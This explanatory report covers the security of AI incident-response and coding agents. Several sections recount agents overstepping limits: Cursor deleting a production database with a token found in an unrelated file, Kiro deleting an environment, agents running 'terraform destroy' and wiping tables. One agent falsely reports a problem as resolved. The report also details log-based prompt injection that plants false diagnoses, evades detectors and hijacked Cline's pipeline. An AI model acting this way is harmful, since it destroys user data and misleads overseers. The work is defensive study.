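According to AWS's *Ask for human support*, DevOps Agent's support cases give AWS's support staff a timeline of its analysis, details of the affected resources, relevant logs, metrics and traces, recent changes to code and settings, and the repairs it recommended. AWS says the agent shares only information related to the investigation, but even relevant logs, such as those of a failed payment, may contain a customer's name or address.

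A read-only role in the cluster doesn't stop an agent from copying a password from a log into a message or ticket, because those actions use other permissions. If developers keep the password out of the log, the agent can't copy it from there.

### Default permissions on Azure and AWS

At Azure SRE Agent's Reader level, most of the standard roles cover only the resource groups that the customer picked. But Microsoft assigns one role, Monitoring Contributor, across the whole subscription so that the agent can handle alerts without further set-up. An agent that the shop team set up for its own resources could therefore close the payroll team's alerts, or change monitoring settings so that the next payroll outage raised no alert.

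The role also widens what the agent can read. Azure's general definition of Monitoring Contributor includes permission to view resources of every type, so the customer's choice of resource groups may limit the agent less than it seems to.

Microsoft's guidance is unclear about how far a customer can reduce these permissions. It says that an agent with no resource groups has no permissions at all, which is hard to reconcile with a role that Microsoft always assigns. It also says that customers can remove whole resource groups but not individual permissions. An administrator who wants a strictly read-only agent should check which roles Azure has assigned to its identity.

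AWS DevOps Agent's default investigation role gets its permissions from a policy that AWS maintains, and AWS describes these permissions as read-only. Beyond reading, the agent can do little more than open tickets and support cases unless directed actions are turned on.

The agent's read permissions have grown quickly. Takayama (2026), in *I investigated the IAM permissions of DevOps Agent as of July 2026*, found nine versions of the policy between 26 March and 2 July. AWS had added permission to list an account's users and to read the findings of its security services, which can include unpatched vulnerabilities and signs of an intrusion. AWS's updates to a policy of this kind apply automatically to every role that uses it. So if a company approved the agent's permissions in March, by July the agent could read more than the company had approved.

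Customers can add read permissions from a list that AWS publishes. At the end of July the list covered eight services. It included permission to read files in S3 (AWS's file storage), records in DynamoDB databases and application parameters, and to decrypt data. Companies often store passwords among those parameters, so these additions could give the agent passwords that let it log in under another identity.

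AWS also limits what the agent can do with permissions that a customer adds. Takayama gave the role full administrator rights and asked the agent to count the events in an audit log. The query scanned about 6.25 gigabytes, but AWS blocked it from writing the result to a file in S3. This single test suggests that a limit outside the customer's role protects a customer who grants that role far too many permissions.

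That limit applies only to AWS. An Agent Space can also include outside tools, which use their own credentials. If one of those tools can change a system outside AWS, a read-only AWS role won't prevent the change.

### An example role

The following Kubernetes role lets an incident agent investigate one application in the shop namespace:

```yaml
apiVersion: rbac.authorization.k8s.io/v1
kind: Role
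metadata:
  namespace: shop
  name: incident-reader
rules:
- apiGroups: [""]
  resources: ["pods", "events", "services"]
  verbs: ["get", "list"]
- apiGroups: [""]
  resources: ["pods/log"]
  verbs: ["get"]
- apiGroups: ["apps"]
  resources: ["deployments", "replicasets"]
  verbs: ["get", "list"]
```

- The `apiVersion` line selects Kubernetes' RBAC format, and `name` is the label that a binding refers to.
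- The lines `kind: Role` and `namespace: shop` confine the permissions to shop.
- The first rule shows the agent which pods are failing, what Kubernetes has recorded about them (such as a failed health check) and how traffic reaches them. The empty quotation marks stand for Kubernetes' core group of resources.
- The second rule lets the agent fetch a pod's logs. This needs only "get".
- The third rule shows the application's current settings and earlier versions of them, so the agent can see what changed before the incident. These resources belong to a group called "apps".

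An administrator would use a RoleBinding to grant the role to a service account created for the agent. The namespace's "default" account would be a poor choice because every pod that doesn't specify an account uses it, so those pods would also get the agent's permissions.

The role deliberately leaves out several things:

- **Secrets**, for the reasons above.
- **ConfigMaps**, which are meant for settings that aren't confidential but may contain a password by mistake. If the agent needs one, the administrator can add a rule that allows "get" on that ConfigMap by name.
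- **`pods/exec`, `pods/attach` and `pods/portforward`**, so that the agent can't run commands or open connections into a pod.
- **`nodes/proxy`**. If the agent needs measurements from the machines themselves, a separate ClusterRole can allow "get" on `nodes/metrics` and `nodes/stats`.
- **"Create", "update", "patch" and "delete"**, which would let the agent make changes and, in some cases, read Secrets indirectly.
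- **"Watch"**, because an agent that looks things up during an investigation doesn't need a continuous stream of changes.
- **Wildcards**, which would add future kinds of resource automatically.

The built-in "view" role would be simpler to use, but it grants read access to most kinds of object in a namespace. It also automatically expands to include the permissions of any ClusterRole with a certain label, whereas a custom role changes only when someone edits it.

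Even this small role can expose credentials. The agent can read whatever programs print to their logs and any password a developer wrote into a Deployment. Kubernetes keeps earlier versions of a Deployment's settings in ReplicaSets, so a password may remain readable after a developer removes it from the current version. The company should replace the password as well as delete it.

### Too little access can mislead the agent

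A role this narrow may lead the agent to a wrong diagnosis. In InfoQ's firewall incident, an agent confined to the shop namespace would have seen the timeouts but not the changed rule, and might have recommended a larger database. AWS warns against very narrow access but offers no test results showing how often it leads to wrong answers.

Takayama's tests give a little evidence about what happens when AWS refuses a request. In June the agent couldn't look up the tables it needed, so it couldn't complete the query. In July it correctly reported that the data was readable and that only writing the result had failed, but Takayama had asked it to quote any permission error exactly.

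Missing information is more dangerous when no request fails, because the agent may not notice the gap. If it lists the pods in the shop namespace, it gets a complete list but no sign that a network component elsewhere has crashed. Telling the agent which systems it cannot see might help it treat its conclusion as provisional.

A company could measure the effect by replaying past incidents with known causes, first with the narrow role and then with a broader one. If the broader role improves the diagnoses, the team can look for the permission that made the difference. The Kubernetes API server can help by logging the requests that RBAC denies, if an administrator sets a sufficiently detailed log level. The team could then add that one permission instead of giving the agent access to the whole cluster.

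## Can an outsider steer the agent through what it reads?

An outsider can steer the agent by planting text in the logs it reads. A public service usually logs a failed request with some of the sender's text, and an incident agent may later read that text as evidence. In published experiments, false but plausible explanations planted this way led agents to recommend or attempt harmful changes, in some tests nearly every time. The exact rates are a poor guide to the agents companies run today because most were measured on models that are now out of date.

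### From a failed request to a harmful repair

An outsider can write text into a system's logs. If they request a page that doesn't exist from an online shop, the web server records an error with the time, their network address, the page they requested and the browser they claim to use. They choose the last two and could write a sentence in either. They could also get a sentence into the log by entering it as the username in a failed login.

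In telemetry injection, an attacker gets a system to record text meant to mislead whoever reads the record, in this case the agent. It is a form of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions or false information in material that a language model will read, such as a web page. Logs are an easy place to plant such text because the attacker needs no account and the company's own software writes the entries. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), a paper on automated intrusion investigation, argues that cloud providers are right to record names and parameters exactly as the sender wrote them. But this also means that every program that later reads the log receives the sender's exact words.

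In an older attack, log injection, the attacker typically breaks the log's format to forge entries or cut them short. Software that enforces the format can prevent this, but it doesn't stop a well-formed entry that has a misleading sentence in place of a username.

Planted text does harm only if four things happen:

1. **Recording.** The system stores the text in its telemetry.
2. **Reading.** The agent fetches that entry during an investigation.
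3. **Adoption.** The model accepts the explanation or remedy in the text.
4. **Action.** The agent, or a person who relies on it, makes the change.

Let $p_1$ to $p_4$ be the probability of each step, given that the earlier ones have happened. One attempt then succeeds with probability $P = p_1 p_2 p_3 p_4$, and at least one of $n$ independent attempts succeeds with probability

$$1 - (1 - P)^n$$

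If each attempt to steer the agent through text it reads has a 2% chance of success, fifty independent attempts have about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, since a text that fails once will probably fail again, and an engineer may notice if the attempts cause many errors. Still, a success rate that looks low in a test may be high enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

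Any change an outsider causes this way belongs to the acting gap. The agent is then a confused deputy, and in one respect a worse one than Hardy's compiler. A Tymshare user had to run the compiler, but the outsider never has to contact the agent, because an alarm or an engineer will start it.

### False diagnoses succeed where orders fail

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues tested the whole attack sequence, up to the agent's proposed repair, in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (USENIX Security 2026). "AIOps" is short for AI in IT operations. Their tool, AIOpsDoom, explores a service's public pages and sends faulty requests that carry the planted text. The resulting errors can also set off the alarm that starts the agent. The tool needs no account and no inside knowledge of the service or its agent.

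The agent's task is to find the cause of the errors and a remedy. The planted text supplies a false cause and a matching remedy that would weaken the system's security. Pasquini and colleagues call this "adversarial reward-hacking", after reward hacking, the tendency of AI systems to take shortcuts that meet a stated goal but miss its purpose.

They used three test applications: a social network, an online shop and a hotel booking service. They combined each with two agent designs, two OpenAI models (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1) and three harmful remedies:

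- adding a source of software that the attacker controls
- returning a program to an old version with a known security flaw
- weakening a setting, for example by switching health checks from an encrypted connection to an unencrypted one

This gave 36 combinations, each run five times, for a total of 180 trials. A trial counted as a success if the remedy the agent submitted matched the attacker's. Another model, o4-mini, judged whether they matched, and the researchers found no errors in the 20 judgments they checked by hand.

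The attack succeeded in 90% of trials. The rate was 97% on the social network, 92% on the shop and 82% on the hotel service. On the hotel service, an outsider could plant text only in web addresses, and the standard encoding of those addresses garbled it. The shop's rate was lower than the social network's partly because the shop produced so much telemetry outside the attacker's control that the agent was less likely to read a planted entry. In a smaller test where the agent inspected the system on a schedule instead of responding to an alarm, the attack worked in 11 of 15 runs.

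Direct commands worked much less well than the false diagnosis. The researchers replaced the diagnosis with ten standard prompt injections, such as telling the model to ignore its previous instructions, and ran each three times in the set-up that had been easiest to attack. None succeeded. The agent identified the text as malicious in just over half of the runs and ignored it in most of the others. Developers train models to resist these familiar phrases, but a false diagnosis looks like something the agent is supposed to find.

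Software that scans text for prompt injection also mostly fails to detect planted diagnoses. Microsoft's Prompt Shields and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 missed all of them, and a research detector called DataSentinel caught 15%.

Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, found a similar pattern with a model that had no tools. In each test, they asked GPT-4o-mini to analyse 120 log entries from attacks, each containing planted text. Direct orders never got the model to label an attack as benign. False claims of authority, such as a note that seemed to come from a security administrator, did so in 68% of cases. When the planted text imitated the end of the log and added a reassuring verdict, 96% of the model's summaries left out the attack or played it down.

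An agent that can only read could therefore hide an intrusion from the engineer who relies on its summary. The strongest of Pandey and Bhujang's simple defences cut the attacks' average success rate from 26.6% to 11.8%. That average includes two kinds of attack that rarely worked, so it understates the risk from the other two. The study tested only one small model on artificial logs.

A person who reviews the agent's plan may not notice the deception either. In one of Pasquini and colleagues' runs, the agent looked up the exact version of the web server and added it to the false diagnosis. This true detail, which the attacker had not supplied, made the rest of the diagnosis more convincing.

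The 90% figure may overstate the risk in practice. The applications had no real fault, so the only alternatives to the planted explanation were other possible causes of the errors the attacker had triggered. The trials also ended when the agent proposed an action, which a company's permissions or approval rules might have blocked. Both models are now old, too. The attack succeeded in 84% of trials with the newer GPT-4.1, compared with 96% with GPT-4o. This hints that later models may resist better, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

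### Replacing strangers' text with labels

Pasquini and colleagues also built a defence, AIOpsShield, which removes outsiders' text before the agent reads it, so the model doesn't have to tell a true diagnosis from a false one. Most log entries follow a fixed pattern with only a few places for outside text, and the defence relies on this.

1. **Find the entry points.** Before the agent goes into service, a program explores the application and lists the places where it accepts input. Engineers add any that the program missed.
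2. **Send a marker.** The program fills every field it can with a unique, harmless string.
3. **Search the telemetry.** Wherever the marker turns up in a log, metric or trace, an outsider can put text there.
4. **Build templates.** For each kind of entry that contains the marker, a language model writes a pattern that separates the fixed parts from the variable ones. It gives each variable part a name, such as "username", and the program marks the outsider's parts as untrusted.
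5. **Replace the values.** When the agent requests telemetry, a filter matches each entry against the templates and puts a label in place of the untrusted text.

If a stranger types a paragraph of false advice into the username box, the agent sees only that "User#12" failed to log in. The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still tell whether one username failed forty times or forty usernames failed once each. Engineers can read the original entry in the log.

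The set-up produced 84 templates for the social network, 12 for the hotel service and 132 for the shop. The researchers then repeated their attacks, and none succeeded.

Losing the original text did little harm to the agent's ordinary work. On 12 tasks with three runs each, the agent succeeded 18 times without the filter and 17 times with it. However, all the tasks came from two kinds of fault, a wrongly configured network port and a missing database user, and neither depends on what a customer typed. If an unusual character in a customer's name crashes the checkout, the filter could hide the evidence the agent needs to find the cause.

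The protection also depends on finding every field that outsiders can fill. A page that the program doesn't explore, or a log message that appears only under rare conditions, leaves a gap. So does an entry with no regular structure for a template to match. The defender has an advantage because they can read the source code and an outsider usually can't. But developers often change applications, and a new error message can create a new field, so a company would probably need to repeat the search whenever it releases new code.

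The researchers tested the filter against their original attacks, and an attacker who knows about it would look for gaps. Even a complete set of templates covers only text that enters through the application, so it doesn't protect an agent from a malicious tool or a false repair guide in its knowledge base. *NetInjectBench* (2026), a set of tests for agents that manage networks, lists tickets and runbooks (written repair procedures) alongside logs as places where an attacker can hide instructions.

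### Eight models and a planted command

The later *LogJack* tests (Shah, 2026) cover more models and give each agent the means to act. Shah stored 42 texts, including application logs, error reports and build pipeline output, in real AWS services. Shah planted a harmful command in 32 of them, often disguised as the official fix for an error. The other ten described realistic errors with nothing planted.

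Shah gave eight models tools for reading these texts and running commands, then tested them on 9 and 10 April 2026 under three instructions. The first said the model could investigate and fix problems, the second told it to report its findings without applying any fix, and the third told it to apply fixes directly. With five runs per text, each model faced 160 attack trials under each instruction. The test software intercepted every command that would have changed something, so none took effect.

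The table gives the share of trials in which a model issued a dangerous command. "Planted" means the model's first dangerous command matched the attacker's word for word, and "any" also includes commands the model wrote itself.

| Model | Planted, fixes allowed | Any, fixes allowed | Any, harmless texts, fixes allowed | Planted, told not to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% | 30.0% |
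| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% | 0% |

Instructing the agent not to apply fixes stopped nearly all planted commands in seven of the models, but Llama still ran them in 30% of trials. A company that uses such an instruction should therefore also restrict the agent to read-only permissions.

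Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran a planted command, but it issued a dangerous command in 31 of 160 trials. For example, a model might reject a planted command that gives a service far more permissions than it needs, then change the permissions in its own way that is still risky. Shah describes Sonnet's dangerous commands as its own attempts to investigate or repair the fault, influenced by the planted text.

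Sonnet issued no dangerous commands in 50 trials with the harmless texts, which supports this explanation. The comparison is rough because the harmless texts described different errors, some of which may have seemed less urgent. Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, issued dangerous commands slightly more often with harmless texts (18%) than with planted ones (15.6%), so much of its risky behaviour needed no attacker. Some of the harmless texts were reports of incidents that engineers had already resolved, and a model could do damage by repeating the old repair. But Opus also ran the attacker's exact command in 14 trials, which no harmless text could have caused.

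Sonnet flagged the planted text in 72% of trials and Opus in 80%, but recognising an attack didn't always prevent damage. Gemini 2.5 Pro once flagged a command as suspicious and removed the address it would have sent data to, but then ran the rest, which would have changed a production setting.

Security filters again missed nearly all the attacks. Azure's Prompt Shield detected one of the 32, Google's Model Armor detected none, and an open source detector detected one and raised a false alarm. All three detected the same texts when Shah removed the surrounding log format. The filters seem to have learned to recognize attacks that appear on their own, so the surrounding timestamps and error codes hid them.

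LogJack has limits of its own. Shah wrote all the texts by hand and used simple text patterns to classify commands as dangerous or safe, without validating that method. The agents could run any command, which many commercial agents can't. The texts were also fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker can revise a text until it works.

### A tuned attack on a resistant model

In August 2026 the security company Tenet showed how much that revision can matter. According to SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections*, Tenet's attack succeeded 90% of the time against the coding agent Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6. The same model never ran a planted command in LogJack.

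The main demonstration used Cloudflare, whose firewall protects many websites. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* explains that the firewall blocked the attacker's request and logged its text word for word. An analyst later asked an agent to review the blocked requests. The agent mistook the attacker's text in the log for a security finding and tried to fix it by changing the settings that direct the company's web traffic, which sent visitors to the attacker. It then reported the problem as resolved.

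Tenet had used one AI agent to develop the wording against another, learning from each refusal what the target would accept. This probably explains much of the difference from LogJack. The two studies also counted different things, since LogJack's 0% covers only exact copies of a planted command. Tenet has a commercial interest in its result because it sells protection against such attacks. Its sample may also be small. If "nine times out of ten" refers to ten attempts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. Even a 55% rate would mean that LogJack's 0% doesn't show immunity.

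In another demonstration, planted text passed from one agent to the next. Seer, an agent from the error-tracking service Sentry, read a false error report and repeated the attacker's remedy as its own conclusion. A coding agent that trusted Seer then carried it out. By then, nothing showed that the advice had come from an outsider. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) proposes that the software around the model attach a source label to every piece of text and keep it through each summary. The software has to add the label itself because an attacker can write a false source into a log.

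The amount of surrounding text may also affect whether an attack succeeds. *The blind sentinel*, from the Emerging Evaluations Project, reports an experiment in which planted text succeeded in 60.4% of runs when the model summarised 10 log entries. With 100 entries, it succeeded in at most 1.2% of runs, although it reached the model every time. The result comes from a newsletter, and large logs may protect incident agents less than it suggests, because these agents usually filter for errors from the failing service, which an attacker can produce.

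Results for the newest models in incident work are scarce. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a more demanding test by the security company Gray Swan, which uses an attacker model trained on many strategies. The attacker model planted text in 85 recorded runs of coding agents and personal assistants, at points that any malicious person could reach. Because it had been trained against Claude models, the report advises caution in comparing different companies' models. The test also allowed planted text of any length, whereas many log fields truncate long text. To find out how its own incident agent would fare, a company has to test it on its own logs with an attacker that can adapt.

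### Who has to make the data trustworthy?

AWS acknowledges the risk in its security guidance for DevOps Agent and makes customers responsible for much of it. AWS takes responsibility for securing the agent's built-in tools and the infrastructure it runs on. Customers must ensure that every connected source contains trusted data that is unlikely to carry a prompt injection, and must limit who can use the systems that feed the agent, including those that produce logs and tickets.

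A company can follow this advice for an internal ticketing system by choosing who may open a ticket. It can't do so for a public website, because anyone who sends a request can put text in the error log. Such a log can accurately record what happened and still contain false statements from a stranger. The customer can fully meet AWS's condition only by filtering out the stranger's text, as AIOpsShield does, or by keeping the agent away from those logs, but keeping it away would remove much of the evidence it needs.

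AWS also lists four safeguards of its own:

- **Few write tools.** This is probably the strongest of the four, because it doesn't depend on the model's judgment, but it no longer fully applies to customers who switch on directed actions.
- **Account boundaries.** The agent can't go beyond the accounts that its roles cover. This limits how far an attack can spread, but not what a misled agent does inside those accounts.
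- **Classifiers.** The models come with software that detects prompt injections. AWS gives no detection rate, and the poor results of other companies' detectors on log entries are a reason to want one.
- **A permanent journal.** The agent can't alter the record of its reasoning and actions. Investigators can therefore trace an attack afterwards, although the journal doesn't stop it.

In the attacks on web services described above, people with no account planted the text. AWS warns that authorized users are more likely to attempt an attack, because they may be able to edit logs or resource tags. That is reasonable for text that only insiders can write.

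The monitoring companies in Tenet's demonstrations are in a similar position. Tenet reported its findings to Cloudflare, Datadog and Sentry in June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls*. Tenet told SC Media that the platforms acknowledge they can't fix the underlying weakness on their side. A platform can't easily remove strangers' text from its logs without making them less useful to engineers, and it doesn't control what a customer's agent can do after reading them.

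### An issue title in Cline's build pipeline

Agents in build pipelines face the same problem, and one such case ended in an unauthorized software release. Cline is an open source AI coding tool developed on GitHub, a site where anyone can report a fault by opening an "issue". On 21 December 2025, its developers added an agent, running Claude Opus 4.5, to sort incoming issues. Rizwan (2026) explains in *Post-mortem*, Cline's account of what followed, that any GitHub user could trigger the agent and that it could run shell commands. The software copied each issue's title straight into the agent's instructions.

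The agent's GitHub permissions let it read the code and write to issues, but not change the code or publish a release. However, it shared a store of temporary files with the pipeline that built Cline's nightly releases, which a list of the agent's permissions would not have shown. Someone who got the agent to run their commands could tamper with those files, and the release pipeline would later use them while it held the publishing credentials.

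In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan describes testing the first step in a copy of the project, where the agent followed the planted instruction every time. He reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and tried several more times to reach Cline, but the company didn't act until he published his findings on 9 February. Cline then removed the agent within half an hour and began to replace its credentials, but it deleted the wrong token for npm, a public registry of software packages, and left the exposed one active.

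On 17 February someone used that token to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool that installed OpenClaw, another AI agent, on users' computers without their consent. The altered version stayed up for about eight hours, and LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites an estimate of roughly 4,000 downloads. Cline found no malicious code in the package and no sign that anyone had taken user data.

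The flaw and the unauthorized release are both well documented, but the link between them is likely but unproven. Khan found signs that someone had tampered with the release pipeline between 31 January and 3 February. He wrote that the issue-sorting agent was the most obvious way in, but that it was unclear whether the attacker had used it. LWN's headline presents the issue title as the established cause.

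Cline has since said that any future automation of this kind will be read-only and have no shell access. Rizwan compares the original design to giving shell access to every GitHub user. An incident agent that reads a public website's error log and can run any command creates a similar risk, except that an attacker wouldn't need a GitHub account.

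## What goes wrong when nobody attacks?

An agent with production credentials can do serious damage by mistake. In 2026 several developers reported that coding agents had deleted live databases while trying to fix minor problems. The agents had far more access than their tasks needed. An incident agent with command-line access and those credentials could do the same. Incident agents also misdiagnose faults. In a May 2026 test on running systems, even the best agent got the cause wrong in more than a quarter of cases.

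### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings and payments. On 24 April 2026 its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database with a single request to Railway, the company that hosts it. The founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gave his account about 30 hours later, while he was still waiting to hear whether Railway could recover the data. Railway's version comes from Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written after the recovery. Together they give this sequence:

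1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system that PocketOS uses for testing.
2. It found that a credential didn't match and decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage.
3. It looked for a token that would let it do so and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains.
4. It sent Railway's API one request to delete the volume. The token was valid, so Railway deleted the volume at once. The volume held production data.
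5. The volume's backups vanished from view as well. The newest one Crane could restore was three months old.

Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. The next day, a Saturday, rental companies had customers at the counter but no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored the old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild three months of bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the database, and Abdelwahab says PocketOS got all its data back, so the harm was mostly disruption.

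The two accounts disagree about whether Railway's tokens can be limited. Crane says they can't, so each one gives full control. Abdelwahab says a customer can limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but that this token covered the whole account. He concedes that Railway's set-up page did not make the choice obvious. Limiting the token to staging would have stopped this request. But Crane also wanted to limit what a token can do, in this case to changing domains, and none of the ordinary tokens Abdelwahab describes allows that.

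Crane and Abdelwahab also disagree about the backups. Crane quotes Railway's documentation, which warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Abdelwahab says the deletion only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate disaster copies at another site. He doesn't say which copy Railway used for the recovery.

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had broken a rule against destructive commands. This reply, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of what went wrong. A language model writes such an explanation afterwards, based on the conversation, and the explanation may not match whatever produced the request. The rule it quoted was about git, a tool for tracking versions of code, so its wording did not cover deleting storage.

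At almost every step, one change could have prevented the loss:

| Step | Change that would have prevented the loss |
|---|---|
| The agent works in staging | Run it in a container that holds only the staging project's files |
| It decides to delete a volume | Require a person's approval for any command that changes infrastructure |
| It finds a token | Keep the token out of files the agent can read |
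| The token works on production | Issue a token that covers only staging |
| Railway deletes the volume at once | Delay every deletion by 48 hours and let the customer undo it |
| The backups disappear | Keep a recent copy that the token cannot delete |

The delay is probably the most dependable of these safeguards, because it works regardless of the agent's reasoning or which token it found. Railway's dashboard already had a delay, and Railway has since added one to the older API route that the agent used. A narrower token would have stopped this request, but an agent trying to finish its task might then have looked for another token. Approval works only if the person notices that the volume belongs to production, which the agent had apparently missed.

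### Kiro and the question of blame

In December 2025, part of Amazon Web Services failed after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own AI coding tool, make changes to it. The Financial Times first reported the failure, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and a system that customers used was down for 13 hours.

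Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically a role with the wrong permissions, and that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or by hand. It said that only AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend, had failed, and only in one of 39 regions. An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro asks for authorization by default before it acts. In its reply, Amazon didn't address whether Kiro chose the deletion.

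The newspaper's sources blamed permissions too. They said the AI tools had the same permissions as staff and that the tools' work did not go through the approval a person's work normally would, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. Tom's Hardware's *AWS outages caused by AI coding bot blunder, report claims* quotes a senior AWS employee who said engineers had let the AI resolve an issue without intervention and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". The employee spoke of at least two outages, but Amazon says the claim of a second event affecting AWS is entirely false. The public evidence doesn't show who is right.

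Amazon's explanation accounts for why the deletion succeeded. With a narrower role, AWS would have refused the request, whether it came from Kiro, a script or an engineer. But a full explanation must also include the agent's decision to delete a working environment, which the permissions allowed but didn't cause. An engineer with the same role could have deleted the environment at any time, but presumably knew not to.

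The disagreement matters for how a company sets permissions. An agent can safely have the same role as an engineer if it chooses destructive steps no more often than people do; otherwise it needs a narrower one. Amazon is right that a person could have made the same mistake, but that doesn't show how often people make it, and nobody seems to have published comparable rates. Amazon went beyond correcting the role and also made peer review mandatory for production access.

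### Commands that looked safe

On 28 July 2026, Claude Opus 5 emptied the production database of a personal website with a command that sounds harmless. The developer had connected the agent to the database and let it run commands and repair the database's structure on its own. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), reconstructs the incident from the developer's Reddit post.

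The agent was using Prisma, a tool that keeps a database's structure in step with an application's code. The agent ran "prisma migrate diff", which compares two versions of that structure. Some comparisons need a "shadow database", a disposable one that Prisma wipes and rebuilds from the project's history of changes. The agent gave the production database's address as the shadow database's. Prisma wiped all 22 tables, including users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. It then rebuilt the structure from an outdated history, so it didn't recreate two tables that were missing from that history.

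The agent then stopped, checked the damage and told the developer what it had done. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other sources.

Will Madden argues in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (2026), a post on Prisma's blog, that losses like this are "tool failures". Prisma's documentation warned users not to give the same address for both databases, but the software wiped the shadow database without requiring confirmation. Madden writes that agents often ignore warnings, and that some tools' error messages even name the option that switches the warning off. Prisma 8 has no shadow database and no command that resets a database. The post is partly an advertisement for that version, but it is also an admission by the tool's maker, and it explains why a comparison could erase data, which the agent's carelessness does not explain.

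Madden concedes that no tool can stop a program that holds the database's credentials from connecting directly and running any command. A database account without permission to drop tables would have blocked the wipe in any version of Prisma. Requiring human approval might not have blocked it, because the person approving could easily have assumed that a command called "diff" was read-only. Kubernetes' "get" permission was similarly misleading, because for years it could be enough to run commands in a pod.

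Human supervision also failed in a case from February. Alexey Grigorev's *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* describes how Claude Code deleted the servers and database behind DataTalks.Club, his platform for online courses. He managed them with Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud resources and lists them in a "state file", which he had left on his old computer. Terraform therefore found no record of existing resources and began to build everything again.

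Grigorev stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old state file across so that the agent could compare the two sets of resources. The agent overwrote the current state file with the old one. It then said it would run "terraform destroy" because removing the duplicates with the tool that had created them would be cleaner. Grigorev thought this was logical and let it run. But the state file now listed the production infrastructure, so Terraform deleted it, along with the database's snapshots.

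AWS found a copy of the database that Grigorev couldn't see in his own account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone held 1.9 million rows. He blames himself because he had overruled the agent's advice to keep the new website's set-up separate from the course platform's, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He had been reading the agent's messages throughout, but he had missed the change of state file a few minutes earlier, so the message about "terraform destroy" made sense as far as he knew. He now runs every Terraform command himself.

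### How often do models find the wrong cause?

An incident agent's most common mistake is probably a wrong diagnosis, rather than a deletion like these. *SREGym* (2026), a test of site reliability engineering (the work of keeping services running), puts faults into a live system and has an agent diagnose and repair them. Depending on the agent and model, the diagnosis was right in 38.1% to 72.6% of cases, and the repair worked in 40.4% to 78.5%. Claude Code had the highest success rate for the whole task. The best repair rate was from Stratus, an agent built for this work, running Claude Sonnet 4.6. *SREGym* attributes this to Stratus's ability to undo a failed repair and try again.

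When the testers added misleading noise, every combination of agent and model diagnosed fewer faults correctly. The noise affected repairs less, because agents often checked their work, found the fault was still there and dropped the wrong explanation. An agent can recover from a bad first guess this way if the repair it tried can be undone.

Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) show the kinds of error more clearly in *CloudIR-Bench*, which uses written reports instead of live systems. They collected 950 public incident reports from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian. They removed any sentence that revealed the cause or the repair, had a model condense the rest, and asked other models to predict the cause and the repair. They graded three models' answers by hand on 125 incidents. Only 26.4% of the causes and 25.9% of the repairs were right, and most of the right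 answers lacked detail. Of the 99 correct causes, seven matched the engineers' explanation precisely.

| Kind of error | Wrong causes (276) | Wrong repairs (278) |
|---|---|---|
| False or invented facts | 84 | 177 |
| Faulty reasoning | 73 | 29 |
| Declined to answer | 16 | 6 |
| Other | 103 | 66 |

The models rarely declined to answer, although the reports often gave them too little information. In one incident, customers of Google's cloud services couldn't attach files to support requests. The cause was a changed setting in a load balancer, which spreads traffic across servers, and part of the fix was to undo the change. GPT-4.1 was among the models tested, and the answer that Tran and colleagues print for this case blamed the backend service, the API or the database. That answer in effect restated the symptom and added a guess, but automatic scoring, which compares wording, still rated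 it highly.

These percentages are weak evidence of how a current incident agent would perform, because the models date from 2025 or earlier and such an agent can fetch logs and test its ideas. An experienced engineer might also fail to find a changed load balancer setting from a summary of the symptoms. The models' tendency to answer without enough evidence is the more useful finding, since an agent with too narrow a role may also lack the evidence it needs.

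In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) examined how models reason about the causes of faults. They gave six open models the alerts from 300 recorded faults in two test applications, along with a map of how each system's parts depend on each other, and asked for three ranked explanations of each fault. Across 48,000 runs, the best model included the right location and type of fault among its three answers 36% of the time on the simpler system and 9% on the larger one. Random guessing would have scored about 6% and 0.4%.

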